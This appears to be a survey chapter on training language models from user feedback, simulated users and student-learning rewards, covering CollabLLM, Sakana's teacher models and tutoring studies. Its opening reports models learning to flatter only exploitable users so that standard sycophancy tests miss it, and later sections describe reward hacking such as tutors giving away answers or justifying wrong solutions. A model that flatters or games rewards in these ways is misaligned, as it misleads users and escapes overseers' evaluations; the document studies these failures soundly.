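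Standard tests often showed no increase in sycophancy or toxicity after training. When only 2% of users rewarded bad behavior, the model's scores were unchanged. OpenAI's planned sycophancy tests could therefore miss a model that flatters only certain people. Model judges caught the most blatant behavior, but only in conversations like those used in training.

The researchers simulated all of these users and designed them to be exploitable, and the largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters. Later work with real users has confirmed the milder effects. OpenAI's update flattered many people, and Meta's model learned to say goodbye. Neither company reported whether its model had singled out a vulnerable minority of users, which average ratings would be unlikely to show.

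*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbot models in commercial use, described similar problems with thumbs-ups. Users often gave none when the model asked a clarifying question but gave one when it delivered the final answer, so a reward model trained on their ratings favored long answers over questions. They also tended to give thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, which encouraged flattery. And because the balance of good and bad ratings differed between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, the reward model could predict ratings well by recognizing the activity instead of judging the reply.

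After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using such signals as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. They kept the signals as one of several scores for choosing among answers the model had already written. This limits the damage because the model has less opportunity to develop new ways to raise that score.

### Rephrased questions as a sign of failure

People also show what they think of an answer by what they do next. If someone asks the same question again in other words, the first answer probably didn't help. People are unlikely to rephrase a question out of politeness, as they might give a thumbs-up.

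In *Reinforcement Learning from Reformulations in Conversational Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, Kaiser, Saha Roy and Weikum (2021) built a system that learns from this signal. It answers factual questions by following links in a large database of facts, for example from a film to its sequel. An answer gets a reward of −1 if the user's next message rephrases the question and +1 if the user moves on to something new. A separate model classifies the message as one or the other. In one example, a user asks "What was the next from Marvel?", gets the name Stan Lee and rephrases the question by asking what came next in the series.

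To provide realistic data, 30 computer science graduates held conversations with an early version of the system, which produced about 205,000 rephrased questions. The trained system found the right answer to about 34% of test questions within five attempts, compared with 22.5% for the best earlier system. On the first attempt, it answered between 2,913 and 3,225 of roughly 11,200 questions correctly, depending on the training setup, compared with 1,980. It did almost as well when the model that detects rephrasing made mistakes and simulated users sometimes gave up on a question.

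But the participants were prompted to rephrase whenever an answer was wrong, so rephrasing was much more closely tied to correctness than it would be in ordinary use. People who don't know the answer can only object to errors they notice. In the data, someone asks which actor played Hawkeye and gets "M\*A\*S\*H Mania", which is obviously not an actor. If the system had named the wrong actor, the user might have moved on, and the mistake would have earned +1. Using the same reward for explanations would discourage obvious nonsense but could reinforce plausible errors.

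Kaiser (2025) returned to this work in a doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Feedback for Conversational Question Answering*. Two later systems in the thesis learn from whether the final answer was right or the whole dialog succeeded, rather than from users' reactions. These signals are closer to what a developer wants, but using them requires knowing what counts as success.

### What users write next

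A model can often learn what was wrong with its answer from a user's message, but not from a reward of −1. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort users' messages from WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages were opening requests and 40% were new requests. Another 27% tried the same task again with some feedback, 5% repeated a request without adding anything, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Retries with feedback were about 21 times as common as praise.

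Their main method uses the content of this feedback:

1. When a user tries again with feedback, the model rewrites its earlier reply in light of the new message.
2. A reward model removes rewrites that are worse than the original, and further filters remove examples of low quality.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write the improved version in the first place.

The third step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model to train the policy. It takes the formula that RLHF uses to predict which of two answers a person prefers and replaces each answer's reward with

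β · log(p_new / p_start),

the same quantity that serves as the KL penalty in RLHF. Training adjusts the model until the formula predicts that the rewrite will win.

Jin and colleagues applied this to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. OpenAI's o3, imitating the user's preferences, judged the model's replies against ChatGPT's original ones. Training raised the Llama model's win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%. Ten human participants also preferred the trained model to the original Llama in 72.6% of comparisons.

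The users' comments accounted for only 5.7 points of this 19.5-point gain. The other 13.8 came from rewriting and training in general, since the win rate still reached 46.3% when the model rewrote its replies without seeing the comments. The method also depended heavily on using a reward model to filter the data. In a separate comparison, the method gained 23.4 points with filtering and only 2.5 without it, because the raw conversations contained poor requests, harmful feedback and messages that contradicted what the user had asked for earlier.

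Jin and colleagues also tested whether feedback could improve reasoning. No public data contained real users correcting hard mathematics, so they simulated users who pointed to a faulty step with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. This is encouraging for correctness, since nobody gave the model the right answer. However, the simulated users knew where the mistakes were because human experts had marked them, and a real student who needs the explanation would often not know where they are.

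Other attempts to learn from such messages have had mixed results. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of feedback from WildChat and a second collection of conversations improved performance on short questions written for a benchmark, but not on longer and more complex ones.

It can be difficult to decide what a follow-up means. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a user asks about the cultural significance of wearing a hood in a fictional world, then asks how its different social classes view the practice. The researchers count the second question as an attempt to improve the first answer, and would train the model to cover social classes from the start. But the user may have asked it because they found the first answer interesting. Under Kaiser and colleagues' rule, the same message might well count as a new question, and the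 first answer would then get a reward of +1.

Someone who has just read an explanation of the last digit of 7^100 might respond in several ways:

- "What do you mean by a cycle?" suggests confusion.
- "Does this work for powers of 8?" suggests interest, and probably some understanding.
- "Shouldn't it be 7?" is a disagreement, which the model should answer without giving in.
- "Now explain it to my ten-year-old" changes the audience and says little about the first explanation.

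If training treats all of these as failures, the model could learn to answer every possible question in advance. Readers also want different things. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 60% seemed to prefer expert-level answers, while 24% seemed to prefer answers that beginners could easily follow. A request for simpler language from someone in the smaller group is a poor reason to simplify answers for users who want expert-level ones.

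### Clarification requests in real conversations

Explicit signs of confusion are more informative than follow-ups in general. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (September 2026), Wang, Bilal and Zaman studied more than 84,000 conversations about finance and health that American users had with ChatGPT and Gemini between July and October 2025. They looked for two signs of difficulty. One was a request for clarification after the user had trouble understanding the AI's reply. They trained a classifier to separate messages such as "I don't get your answer" from questions about the subject, such as "what does this term mean".

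The other sign was a repeated prompt. A program removed common words from each prompt, compared it with all the earlier ones in the conversation, and counted it as a repetition if its similarity to any of them was at least 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. This looser measure would give "best savings account for students" and "best savings account for retirees" a similarity of about 0.8 because they share most of their letters, even though the user may just want to know both.

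Wang and colleagues report odds ratios, adjusted for topic and other measured differences, where a figure above 1 means that difficulty was more likely. Conversations in which people were trying to learn about finance had 2.57 times the odds of a clarification request and 1.80 times the odds of a repeated prompt. For simple requests for information, the figures were 0.75 and 0.81. So a developer who compared explanations across topics could penalize a model for teaching difficult subjects. GRPO avoids this by comparing answers to the same question, but real users normally see only one answer.

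Replies that scored as easier to read on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on the length of words and sentences, were followed by slightly more requests for clarification, with an odds ratio of about 1.01 per point. The scores had no significant relationship with repeated prompts. The formula can't detect a missing step or an undefined idea, so a reply with short words and sentences can still be confusing.

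Longer replies were associated with fewer repeated prompts, with an odds ratio of about 0.997 per word, or roughly a quarter lower odds per 100 extra words. Part of this could be an artifact of how the researchers averaged reply length. They used only the replies before the repetition in conversations that had one, and all the replies in conversations that didn't. If replies tend to grow longer as conversations go on, conversations without repetitions would have longer replies on average even if length made no difference.

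The effect of length also depended on the text's density, which Wang and colleagues measured as the ratio of nouns, verbs and adjectives to other words. In the finance conversations, longer replies were associated with fewer clarification requests when density was low, but with more when it was high. This fits the idea that extra words help when they spell out connections and hurt when they give the reader more to absorb. It also suggests that rewarding brevity or length alone would help some explanations and harm others.

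These are correlations, and the researchers do not claim that changing a reply's length or density would have prevented the confusion. Gemini conversations, for example, had about four times the odds of a repeated prompt, but people chose which system to use and may have brought different questions to each. To learn which explanation is clearer, a developer would need to compare how similar readers respond to different explanations of the same thing, which ordinary conversation logs rarely show.

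## Rewarding the whole conversation with simulated users: CollabLLM

CollabLLM, which Microsoft developed with researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech, rewards a model's replies based on how a conversation with a simulated user goes after each one. Simulated users let a developer compare several replies at the same point in a conversation, where a real user would normally see only one. According to Microsoft Research, the work won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

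CollabLLM addresses a problem with RLHF, which mostly rewards each reply on its own. Suppose a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a Python library, but doesn't say which splitting method to use or whether to discard common words such as "the". A reply that guesses and writes code looks more helpful than one that asks, so training favors guessing. In the paper's example, the original model, Llama-3.1-8B, removed the common words without asking. The simulated user objected, but the final code was still wrong. The model trained with CollabLLM first asked about the splitting method, error handling and installation, and its code then passed every test.

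### Scoring a reply by what follows

CollabLLM scores a candidate reply in four steps:

1. A simulated user responds to the reply, and the conversation continues for up to two more turns. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, with a prompt that gives it a goal.
2. The simulation runs three times, because the same reply can lead to different conversations.
3. Each of the three conversations receives a score.
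4. The average of the three scores is the candidate's reward, which the researchers call the multiturn-aware reward.

The score of one conversation is

R = S − min(λ · tokens, 1) + I.

S is task success, such as whether the code passes its tests. The second term penalizes length, with λ set to 0.0005 for code and mathematics and 0.0001 for documents, whose lengths vary more. I is an interactivity score from 0 to 1 that another language model assigns.

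With invented numbers, the two replies about the text file might score as follows:

| Reply | Code passes | Tokens | Interactivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks first, future 1 | Yes | 600 | 0.9 | 1 − 0.30 + 0.9 = 1.60 |
| Asks first, future 2 | Yes | 800 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.40 + 0.8 = 1.40 |
| Asks first, future 3 | No | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0 − 0.50 + 0.8 = 0.30 |
| Guesses, future 1 | No | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0 − 0.50 + 0.4 = −0.10 |
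| Guesses, future 2 | Yes | 1,200 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.60 + 0.5 = 0.90 |
| Guesses, future 3 | No | 1,400 | 0.4 | 0 − 0.70 + 0.4 = −0.30 |

The question gets an average reward of 1.10 and the guess 0.17, so training makes the question more likely. The researchers compared several rewards on their real versions of these replies. A helpfulness judge rated the guess higher. Task success alone gave both replies zero, because the guess contained wrong code and the question contained none. The question scored much higher than the guess only when the reward included simulated future turns of the conversation.

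The formula has no separate term for clarity, although the instructions for judging interactivity mention clarity alongside engagement and understanding the user's needs. The researchers say a developer could add a clarity term. Developers can add measures and change their weights using *Recipe*, nano-verl's guide to running the method.

The formula also adds its parts together without requiring a correct result, so a failed conversation can score higher than a successful one. A conversation that fails after 400 tokens with perfect interactivity scores 0 − 0.2 + 1 = 0.8, while one that produces working code after 1,400 tokens with an interactivity of 0.4 scores 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7. The judge's instructions exclude correctness from the interactivity score, so a wrong answer doesn't lower that score.

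### Task success and interactivity

The researchers had the method rank candidate replies in simulated conversations, then used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to prefer the higher-ranked ones. In the "online" version, the model kept generating new conversations as it trained. They also trained a version with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. They tested the models on three tasks, again with GPT-4o-mini as the user:

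- **Documents.** The user wants something like one of 100 articles from the website Medium. The measure of success is BLEU, which scores overlap in wording with the original article.
- **Code.** The user needs a program for one of 600 problems, and the measure is how often the final code passes its tests.
- **Mathematics.** The user brings one of 200 problems from the hardest level of the MATH collection, and a language model checks the final answer.

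One baseline was the original model. The other was the same model with a prompt that told it to ask clarifying questions.

| | Documents: BLEU | Documents: interactivity | Code: pass rate | Code: interactivity | Math: accuracy | Math: interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 46.0 | 9.3% | 22.0 | 11.0% | 44.0 |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 62.0 | 11.0% | 33.7 | 12.5% | 46.0 |
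| CollabLLM, PPO | 38.5 | 78.0 | 14.0% | 40.7 | 13.0% | 52.0 |
| CollabLLM, online DPO | 36.8 | 92.0 | 13.0% | 52.0 | 16.5% | 60.0 |

The researchers report average relative improvements of 18.5% in task success and 46.3% in interactivity. In absolute terms, the online DPO version gained 2 to 4 points in task success and 14 to 30 points in interactivity over the prompted model. The four-point gain in mathematics is eight problems out of 200, and the two-point gain in code is 12 out of 600, so either could be due to chance. More persuasively, all four versions they trained beat the original model on all three tasks. Conversations also became shorter, from about 3,400 tokens to 2,370 in mathematics.

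So task success did not fall as interactivity rose. However, the PPO version did better than online DPO on documents and code despite being less interactive, so the most interactive model was not always the most successful. The researchers did not train a version that used simulated futures to reward task success alone, so we can't tell whether rewarding interactivity reduced task success.

Training also made the model ask more unnecessary questions. The researchers tested the version trained on code with clear and ambiguous questions about short stories. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

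The CollabLLM researchers note on their project page that asking more questions is not always better, and that the right amount depends on the task. In the game Twenty Questions, for example, answering too early defeats the purpose. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026), which presents a method for training models to ask questions as they reason, reports that rewarding helpfulness alone raised accuracy in mathematics conversations but led to the most excessive questioning. The model also learned to ask slightly more questions, and more informative ones, when GPT-4o-mini simulated the user than when a smaller Llama model did.

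### The writing study

CollabLLM also did well with real users. The researchers recruited 201 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each participant exchanged at least eight messages with one of three assistants: the original model, the prompted model or CollabLLM.

Participants who worked with CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model and took 10.4% less time. In the CollabLLM group, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another praised CollabLLM for raising things they had never thought of. Some participants, though, said CollabLLM asked them to repeat information.

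This is better evidence that people value the questions than the simulations are. It is weak evidence of correctness, because participants rated documents they had helped write and nobody checked the documents for errors. The study also didn't involve explanations, so it couldn't measure whether anyone learned anything.

### How closely simulated users match people

CollabLLM prompts the simulated user to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and have limited knowledge. But in the document task, the simulator can also see the finished article, so it knows from the start what it wants, which a person often discovers only by reading a draft. Similarly, if a simulated student could see the full solution for the last digit of 7^100, its questions would be poor evidence of what confuses a beginner.

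Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, compared simulated users with 107 real ones, who held 909 conversations about mathematics problems and documents. Several of the researchers had also worked on CollabLLM. In the tutoring conversations, people wrote an average of 15.5 words per message, while GPT-4o, given a basic prompt to play the student, wrote 87.6. A simulated student that explains its reasoning at this length gives the tutor much more information than real students usually do.

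Detailed profiles of individual users, describing traits such as how they give feedback, shortened the messages to 23.5 words. In tutoring, they also raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings of assistants from 0.61 to 0.77. But GPT-4o had extracted each profile from a real person's conversation, which a developer wouldn't have for a new user. In about a third of the 34 cases where two people worked on the same problem with the same assistant, only one of them reached the right answer, so an explanation that works for one simulated student may fail for many real ones.

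*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) argues that models trained to be good assistants make poor simulated users. GPT-4o-mini rarely recognized when a real user would have ended a conversation, and a detector of AI-written text rated its messages as almost certainly AI-written. The researchers trained a simulator, UserLM-8b, on the user messages from about 344,000 WildChat conversations, and it did much better on both tests. GPT-4o scored 57.4% on mathematics and code tasks when UserLM-8b played the user, compared with 73.2% when GPT-4o-mini did.

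Some of this drop may have come from flaws in UserLM-8b. It left out more of the necessary information than the GPT simulators did, and added its own requirements in 43.8% of conversations. Real users do both, but the experiment included no human users, so it couldn't measure how often.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did include human users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play customers with airline and shopping problems, and tested 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which were more cooperative and gave more information at the start. On a 100-point scale of similarity to people, GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 and the best simulator 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. UserLM-8b, whose training on general chats did not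 prepare it to play a customer, scored only 62.0 and in some conversations introduced itself as a customer-service agent.

Simulated users make some tasks easier for an assistant than real people do, but not all. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant on shopping tasks with people in four countries. On tasks where the assistant had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39% of the time with Americans. But on tasks where it had failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded 31% of the time. Part of the second difference may be chance, because the researchers chose those tasks based on the failures.

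The errors were also larger for some groups. Success rates with real people differed from the simulated rates by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). A developer who trained only against simulated users might not notice that the model worked less well for some people.

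### Training with more realistic users

An unrealistic simulated user matters most if it teaches the model the wrong behavior. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by changing only the simulator. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, with the same judges scoring whole conversations. One copy practiced with a larger Qwen model prompted to act as a user, and another practiced with the same larger model after it was trained on WildChat users' messages.

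The researchers then ran a writing study with 283 people, following CollabLLM's procedure. At each turn, participants chose between replies from two assistants. They preferred the copy trained with the prompted user to the original model 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the copy trained with the more realistic user 58.1% of the time.

When tested with the simulated user it had trained with, the first copy scored 88.5 out of 100, compared with 68.5 for the original model. With the more realistic user, it scored 72.9, while the copy trained with that user scored 82.5. A developer who tested the first copy only with the user from its training would have greatly overestimated its progress.

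This result casts doubt on prompted simulators but doesn't refute CollabLLM's study, which used different models and rewarded each reply based on simulations of how the conversation would continue. It does suggest that using a more capable model as the user is not enough, because replacing the prompted user with a newer and larger model brought no significant improvement, although making the WildChat-trained user larger did help.

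Suh and colleagues also tested the copies on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests with checklists for judging the replies. The copy trained with the realistic user improved significantly on clarity, with no significant change in numerical accuracy or code correctness. This suggests that a model can learn to communicate better without becoming less correct, although language models judged the clarity and the trained model was small.

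*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested CollabLLM's offline version, which learns from conversations generated in advance, on another small model, Gemma-3-4B. The paper compared this version with GRPO training in live conversations with two simulators, one an ordinary prompted model and the other the same model after training on examples of user behavior.

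| Training | Documents: BLEU | Math: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| CollabLLM, offline | 33.1 | 82.3% |
| Live, ordinary simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Live, trained simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

CollabLLM's offline version barely improved on the untrained model. Training in live conversations with the ordinary simulator improved the model's mathematics but made its documents worse. Wang and colleagues blame the simulator for accepting bad work and giving away the answer. They describe the trained simulator as grounded in human behavior, but its training examples came from conversations in which a larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of simulator matters, but not that a more humanlike simulator is better.

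More recent work trains simulators to be difficult in realistic ways. *MIMESIS* (2026) adds a training stage based on 13 categories of user behavior, which raised its simulator's score on one user-simulation benchmark from 73.9 to 80.2. The simulator remained cooperative when the scenario didn't call for difficult behavior.

### The cost of simulating the future

Each training step requires more computation with simulation. With CollabLLM's settings, rewarding a group of 16 candidate replies for just one turn of the original conversation takes 48 simulated conversations. If each runs for two turns, the simulator writes 96 messages, the policy writes 96 more replies, and a judge then scores all 48 conversations.

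Simulated users are still far cheaper than people. In the tutoring conversations that Dou and colleagues collected, people cost $5.33 per conversation and simulated users with profiles cost $0.09. At roughly those rates, a run the size of Samyani and Jozdien's, with 51,200 candidate replies, would cost about $3,400 with simulated users and $210,000 with people.

Looking further ahead costs more and also gives the simulator's errors more time to accumulate. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how far a policy's total reward with a simulator can differ from its total reward with real users. If the simulator's error is δ at every turn and no turn's reward exceeds R_max in size, then over H turns the difference is at most

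R_max · δ · H(H + 1) / 2.

This gives 3δR_max for two turns and 36δR_max for eight. The limit grows this quickly because it adds up a reward from every turn. With a single reward for the whole conversation, as in CollabLLM, the same reasoning gives a limit proportional to the number of turns, so eight turns would allow four times the error of two. CollabLLM tested looking one, two and three turns ahead, and chose two as a compromise between better results and cost.

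Developers can also save computing power by having the simulated user judge the assistant's replies. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulator rates each reply while reading it, and these ratings become the reward. Small assistants trained this way satisfied more of WildBench's checklists than assistants trained with a separate judge, and took much less computation to train. But training would then depend on the simulator for both the conversation and the reward. Zhou and colleagues found that language models generally rated the quality of an interaction more generously than people did.

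## Rewarding what a student learns: models trained to teach

CollabLLM's reward depends on whether a conversation produced working code or a good document, but a user can get either without understanding it. A more direct test of an explanation is what the learner can do afterwards. Researchers at Sakana AI and ETH Zurich have trained models with rewards based on this test, using a second language model as the learner.

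### Explaining a solution the teacher already has

Developers often train small reasoning models on the chains of thought of a large one, a process called distillation. Sakana AI argues that this doesn't match the large model's own training, which rewarded it for solving problems and not for writing anything instructive. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a model to teach instead:

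1. The teacher, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, receives a problem and its full written solution.
2. It writes explanations that connect the two.
3. A student model of the same size reads the problem and an explanation, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each token of the solution.
4. GRPO makes the explanations with higher rewards more likely.

The reward has two terms:

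r = r_solution − λ · r_steps

r_solution = average of log p + α · (lowest log p)

r_steps = average of D + α · (highest D)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to a token of the correct solution after reading the explanation. D is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's predictions of each token in the explanation. The teacher makes its prediction with access to the solution, while the student has only the problem and the explanation so far. The researchers set λ to 3 and α to 0.01.

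The solution term prevents explanations that teach the student nothing, such as a vague remark that the digits follow a pattern. But the teacher could score well on it by just stating the answer.

The steps term prevents this by penalizing a step less when the text before it has prepared the reader. Suppose the student gives each of the four possible last digits of 7^100 a 25% chance. If the explanation opens with "1", the teacher is nearly certain of that token, so D is about ln(1/0.25) = 1.39. If the explanation first gives the cycle of last digits and notes that 100 is a multiple of 4, the student might already give "1" a 95% chance, and D is only about 0.05.

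If the reward used only averages, the teacher could make up for a difficult step by adding easy tokens. Adding 50 easy tokens to a 50-token explanation halves the effect of a single D of 1.39 on the average, but leaves the highest D unchanged.

Cetin and colleagues confirmed these effects by removing parts of the reward. Without the steps term, the teacher learned to copy the solution, and training on its explanations lowered students' average score on three benchmarks from 39.2% to 34.1%. Without the highest and lowest values, the explanations became repetitive and grew to almost twice the length of DeepSeek-R1's, though students still averaged 47.4%.

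The main comparison is between students trained on explanations from the researchers' own teacher and students trained on explanations of the same problems from DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly 100 times as large as that teacher. Another AI model first tidied R1's explanations. The scores are averages over competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

| Explanations used for training | 7B student | 32B student |
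|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 53.2% |
| 1,000 from DeepSeek-R1 | 42.4% | 65.6% |
| 1,000 from the 7B teacher | 47.4% | 71.4% |
| 17,000 from DeepSeek-R1 | 46.6% | 71.5% |
| 17,000 from the 7B teacher | 49.5% | 73.2% |

Training on a thousand explanations from the small teacher worked about as well as training on 17,000 from R1. The differences between the last two rows are less certain, partly because one of the three benchmarks, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems, and the students' scores on it differed by one problem. On one set of coding problems, the 7B student did slightly better with R1's explanations (36.1% against 34.6%). The small teacher had also trained briefly on R1's reasoning before reinforcement learning began, so it wasn't independent of R1.

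A separate experiment supports the choice of reward. Before reinforcement learning, Cetin and colleagues had the teacher write 16 explanations of each problem, ranked them by reward and trained 16 students, one on the explanations at each rank. The students' scores rose with the rank of their explanations (correlation above 0.89).

### Separating the explainer from the solver

Giving the teacher the solution avoids several difficulties of combining clarity and correctness in one reward. The teacher gets a different score for each explanation, even on problems it could never have solved, whereas a correctness gate provides no information when every answer is wrong. The teacher doesn't choose the answer, so clear writing can't make up for a wrong one. If a different model solves the problems, training the explainer can't make the solver less accurate. That loss of accuracy is the legibility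 tax a developer would most want to avoid.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) applies the same idea to a solver that has already been trained. The solver writes a solution, and a second model, the translator, learns to rewrite it so that it is easier to check. Legibility improved in the examples without loss of accuracy, but the paper leaves tests with human readers to future work.

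The main limitation is that someone has to know the answer. Cetin and colleagues acknowledge that where no solutions exist, a small teacher may again have to rely on larger models. People mostly ask chatbots questions they don't know the answer to, so in practice the explainer would work from whatever answer the solver produced.

Neither the solution term nor the steps term depends on whether the solution is correct, so if the solver is wrong, the explainer will learn to justify the mistake. Suppose the explainer is given 3 as the last digit of 7^100. The solution term would reward any text that makes 3 seem likely, such as a claim that 100 is three more than a multiple of 4. The steps term would penalize that claim if the student found it improbable, but not if the student missed the error.

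The explanations are also less faithful, because a teacher that starts from the solution writes plausible reasoning that leads to it, which may not be the reasoning the solver used.

### A tutor that has to hold a conversation

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to tutor without being told the answer. Its student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, works on mathematics problems that it solves alone between 1% and 60% of the time. After up to 16 turns of conversation, the student tries the same problem eight times with the conversation still in its context. A judge model then checks whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether its messages were brief, natural and suitable for a student.

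The reward is

r = s + λ(t − 1),

where s is the share of the eight attempts that are correct, and t is 1 if the judge approves the conversation on every count and 0 otherwise. The weight λ is therefore a penalty for bad teaching. Suppose a tutor that states the answer gets the student to 8 out of 8, and a tutor that gives hints gets it to 5 out of 8. Stating the answer earns 1 − λ and giving hints earns 0.625, so hints win once λ is above 0.375.

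The researchers trained versions with different weights and tested them on 500 new problems. The teaching score comes from a separate model that was not used in training.

| Weight λ | Gain in student's solve rate | Conversations that gave away the solution | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained tutor | 11.3 points | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% | 2.7 |
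| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% | 4.4 |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give the solution away. A penalty weight of 0.5 removed most of this behavior, cutting it by 64 percentage points while lowering the student's gain by only 5.3 points. Results at higher weights are irregular. A weight of 1.25 did better than 1.0 in every column, so small differences between neighboring rows are probably due to chance.

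The tutor's own problem-solving declined only slightly on most tests. A variant that gives any disapproved conversation a fixed penalty lost between 0.6 and 1.8 points on three standard benchmarks. Training the same model to imitate approved conversations instead lowered its score on one of them, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, by 9.4 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues conclude that their method preserves reasoning, but problem-solving accuracy on another benchmark, MathTutorBench, fell from 87% to 86% with no penalty, to 79% with a penalty weight of 0.75 and to 83% with a weight of 1.25. The loss therefore seems to come from rewarding good teaching rather than from reinforcement learning itself, though three versions are too few to be sure.

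The tutor also starts out able to solve only about 66% of the problems it teaches, so it makes mistakes that Sakana's teacher could not. In one problem, someone presses the square-root key instead of the square key and gets 9. The number entered must have been 81, so the right key would have given 81², or 6,561. In a conversation the paper presents as an example of good guidance, the tutor leads its student to 81 and congratulates the student on working out the answer. DeepSeek-V3 reached 6,561 on the same problem, but did all the work itself.

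The judge's instructions cover how the tutor teaches but not whether what it teaches is true, so a tutor's error lowers the reward only if it makes the student's attempts fail. If all eight attempts fail and the judge approves, the reward is 0. If the tutor simply states the right answer, the reward is 1 − λ, which is below 0 whenever the weight λ is above 1. At a weight of 1.25, training would therefore favor a conversation that teaches a mistake well over one that gives away the right answer.

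### Testing the student without the tutor's words

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), two of whom also worked on the 2025 study, argue in *The Assistance Dilemma* that the 2025 reward favored telling the student the answer because the student was tested on the tutored problem while it could still see the tutor's words. A student that has read "the answer is 1" can repeat it without having learned anything.

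They changed the test in two ways. The student now faces a new problem that needs the same method, as 3^51 does after a lesson on 7^100. The program also replaces everything the tutor wrote with the word "(hidden)", so the student can use only what it wrote itself. The reward is the share of possible improvement that the student achieves:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before).

A student that goes from 25% to 55% gains 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4. If the student gets worse, the reward is the plain difference. The tutor earns the full gain only if it keeps its messages short, says nothing false and doesn't give away the solution. A judge model checks the last two conditions, and the tutor gets a fixed penalty for failing either. Checking for false statements extends the correctness gate from the final answer to everything the tutor says.

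The new test did not stop the tutor from giving away solutions. Macina and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter tutor with and without the two gates. It gave away the solution in 31% of conversations with the gates and 61% without them, but the student's gain was almost the same (0.25 and 0.23). The student could copy the tutor's solution into its own messages and reuse it later. Giving away the solution no longer helped, but it did no harm either, so training did not discourage it. This comparison is based on a single training run for each version.

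A larger tutor was not always better. The 14-billion-parameter tutor gave away the solution about as often as the 4-billion-parameter one (32%), and its student gained less (0.21). Training the 27-billion-parameter tutor raised its student's gain from 0.22 to 0.29 without weakening the tutor's own problem-solving, but the tutor gave away the solution in 9% of conversations both before and after training. Under the new study's conditions, the 2025 tutor gave away the solution in 83% of conversations, and its untrained base model in 93%. The original study reported 29% for that base model, so the conditions or the standard must have been very different.

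Training also changed the mix of moves the 27-billion-parameter tutor made. Guiding questions rose from 23% to 41% of its moves, requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9% to 22%, and explaining fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. The gates account for part of this shift because they penalize giving too much away. Still, rewarding learning may produce a model that explains less rather than better. That may suit a student doing homework, but not an engineer who has asked what a bug fix does.

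### Whether people would learn from the same teaching

Every learner so far has been a language model that can attend to a whole conversation at once. Macina and colleagues note that such students lack human learners' emotions, typical misconceptions and limited working memory. The explanations from Sakana's teacher were on average 39% longer than R1's, and the extra length adds little work for a model but could exhaust a person. Its steps term makes each step natural for a small Qwen model, but a person might not be able to follow it. Kernion has the same worry about models that learn to write for other models.

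Some direct evidence suggests that the two audiences differ. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on four kinds of reasoning: R1's chains of thought, summaries of them, explanations of them written afterwards, and verifiably correct reasoning generated by a program. R1's original text produced the best models, but the 100 people in the study rated it the least interpretable. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a companion paper, concludes that making reasoning correct and easy to interpret can reduce the accuracy of models trained on it.

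These ratings didn't measure what people had understood, and the models learned by imitating the text, which isn't how people learn. But Sakana's teacher writes in the same form as R1's chains of thought, for the same purpose, and nobody has tested its explanations on people.

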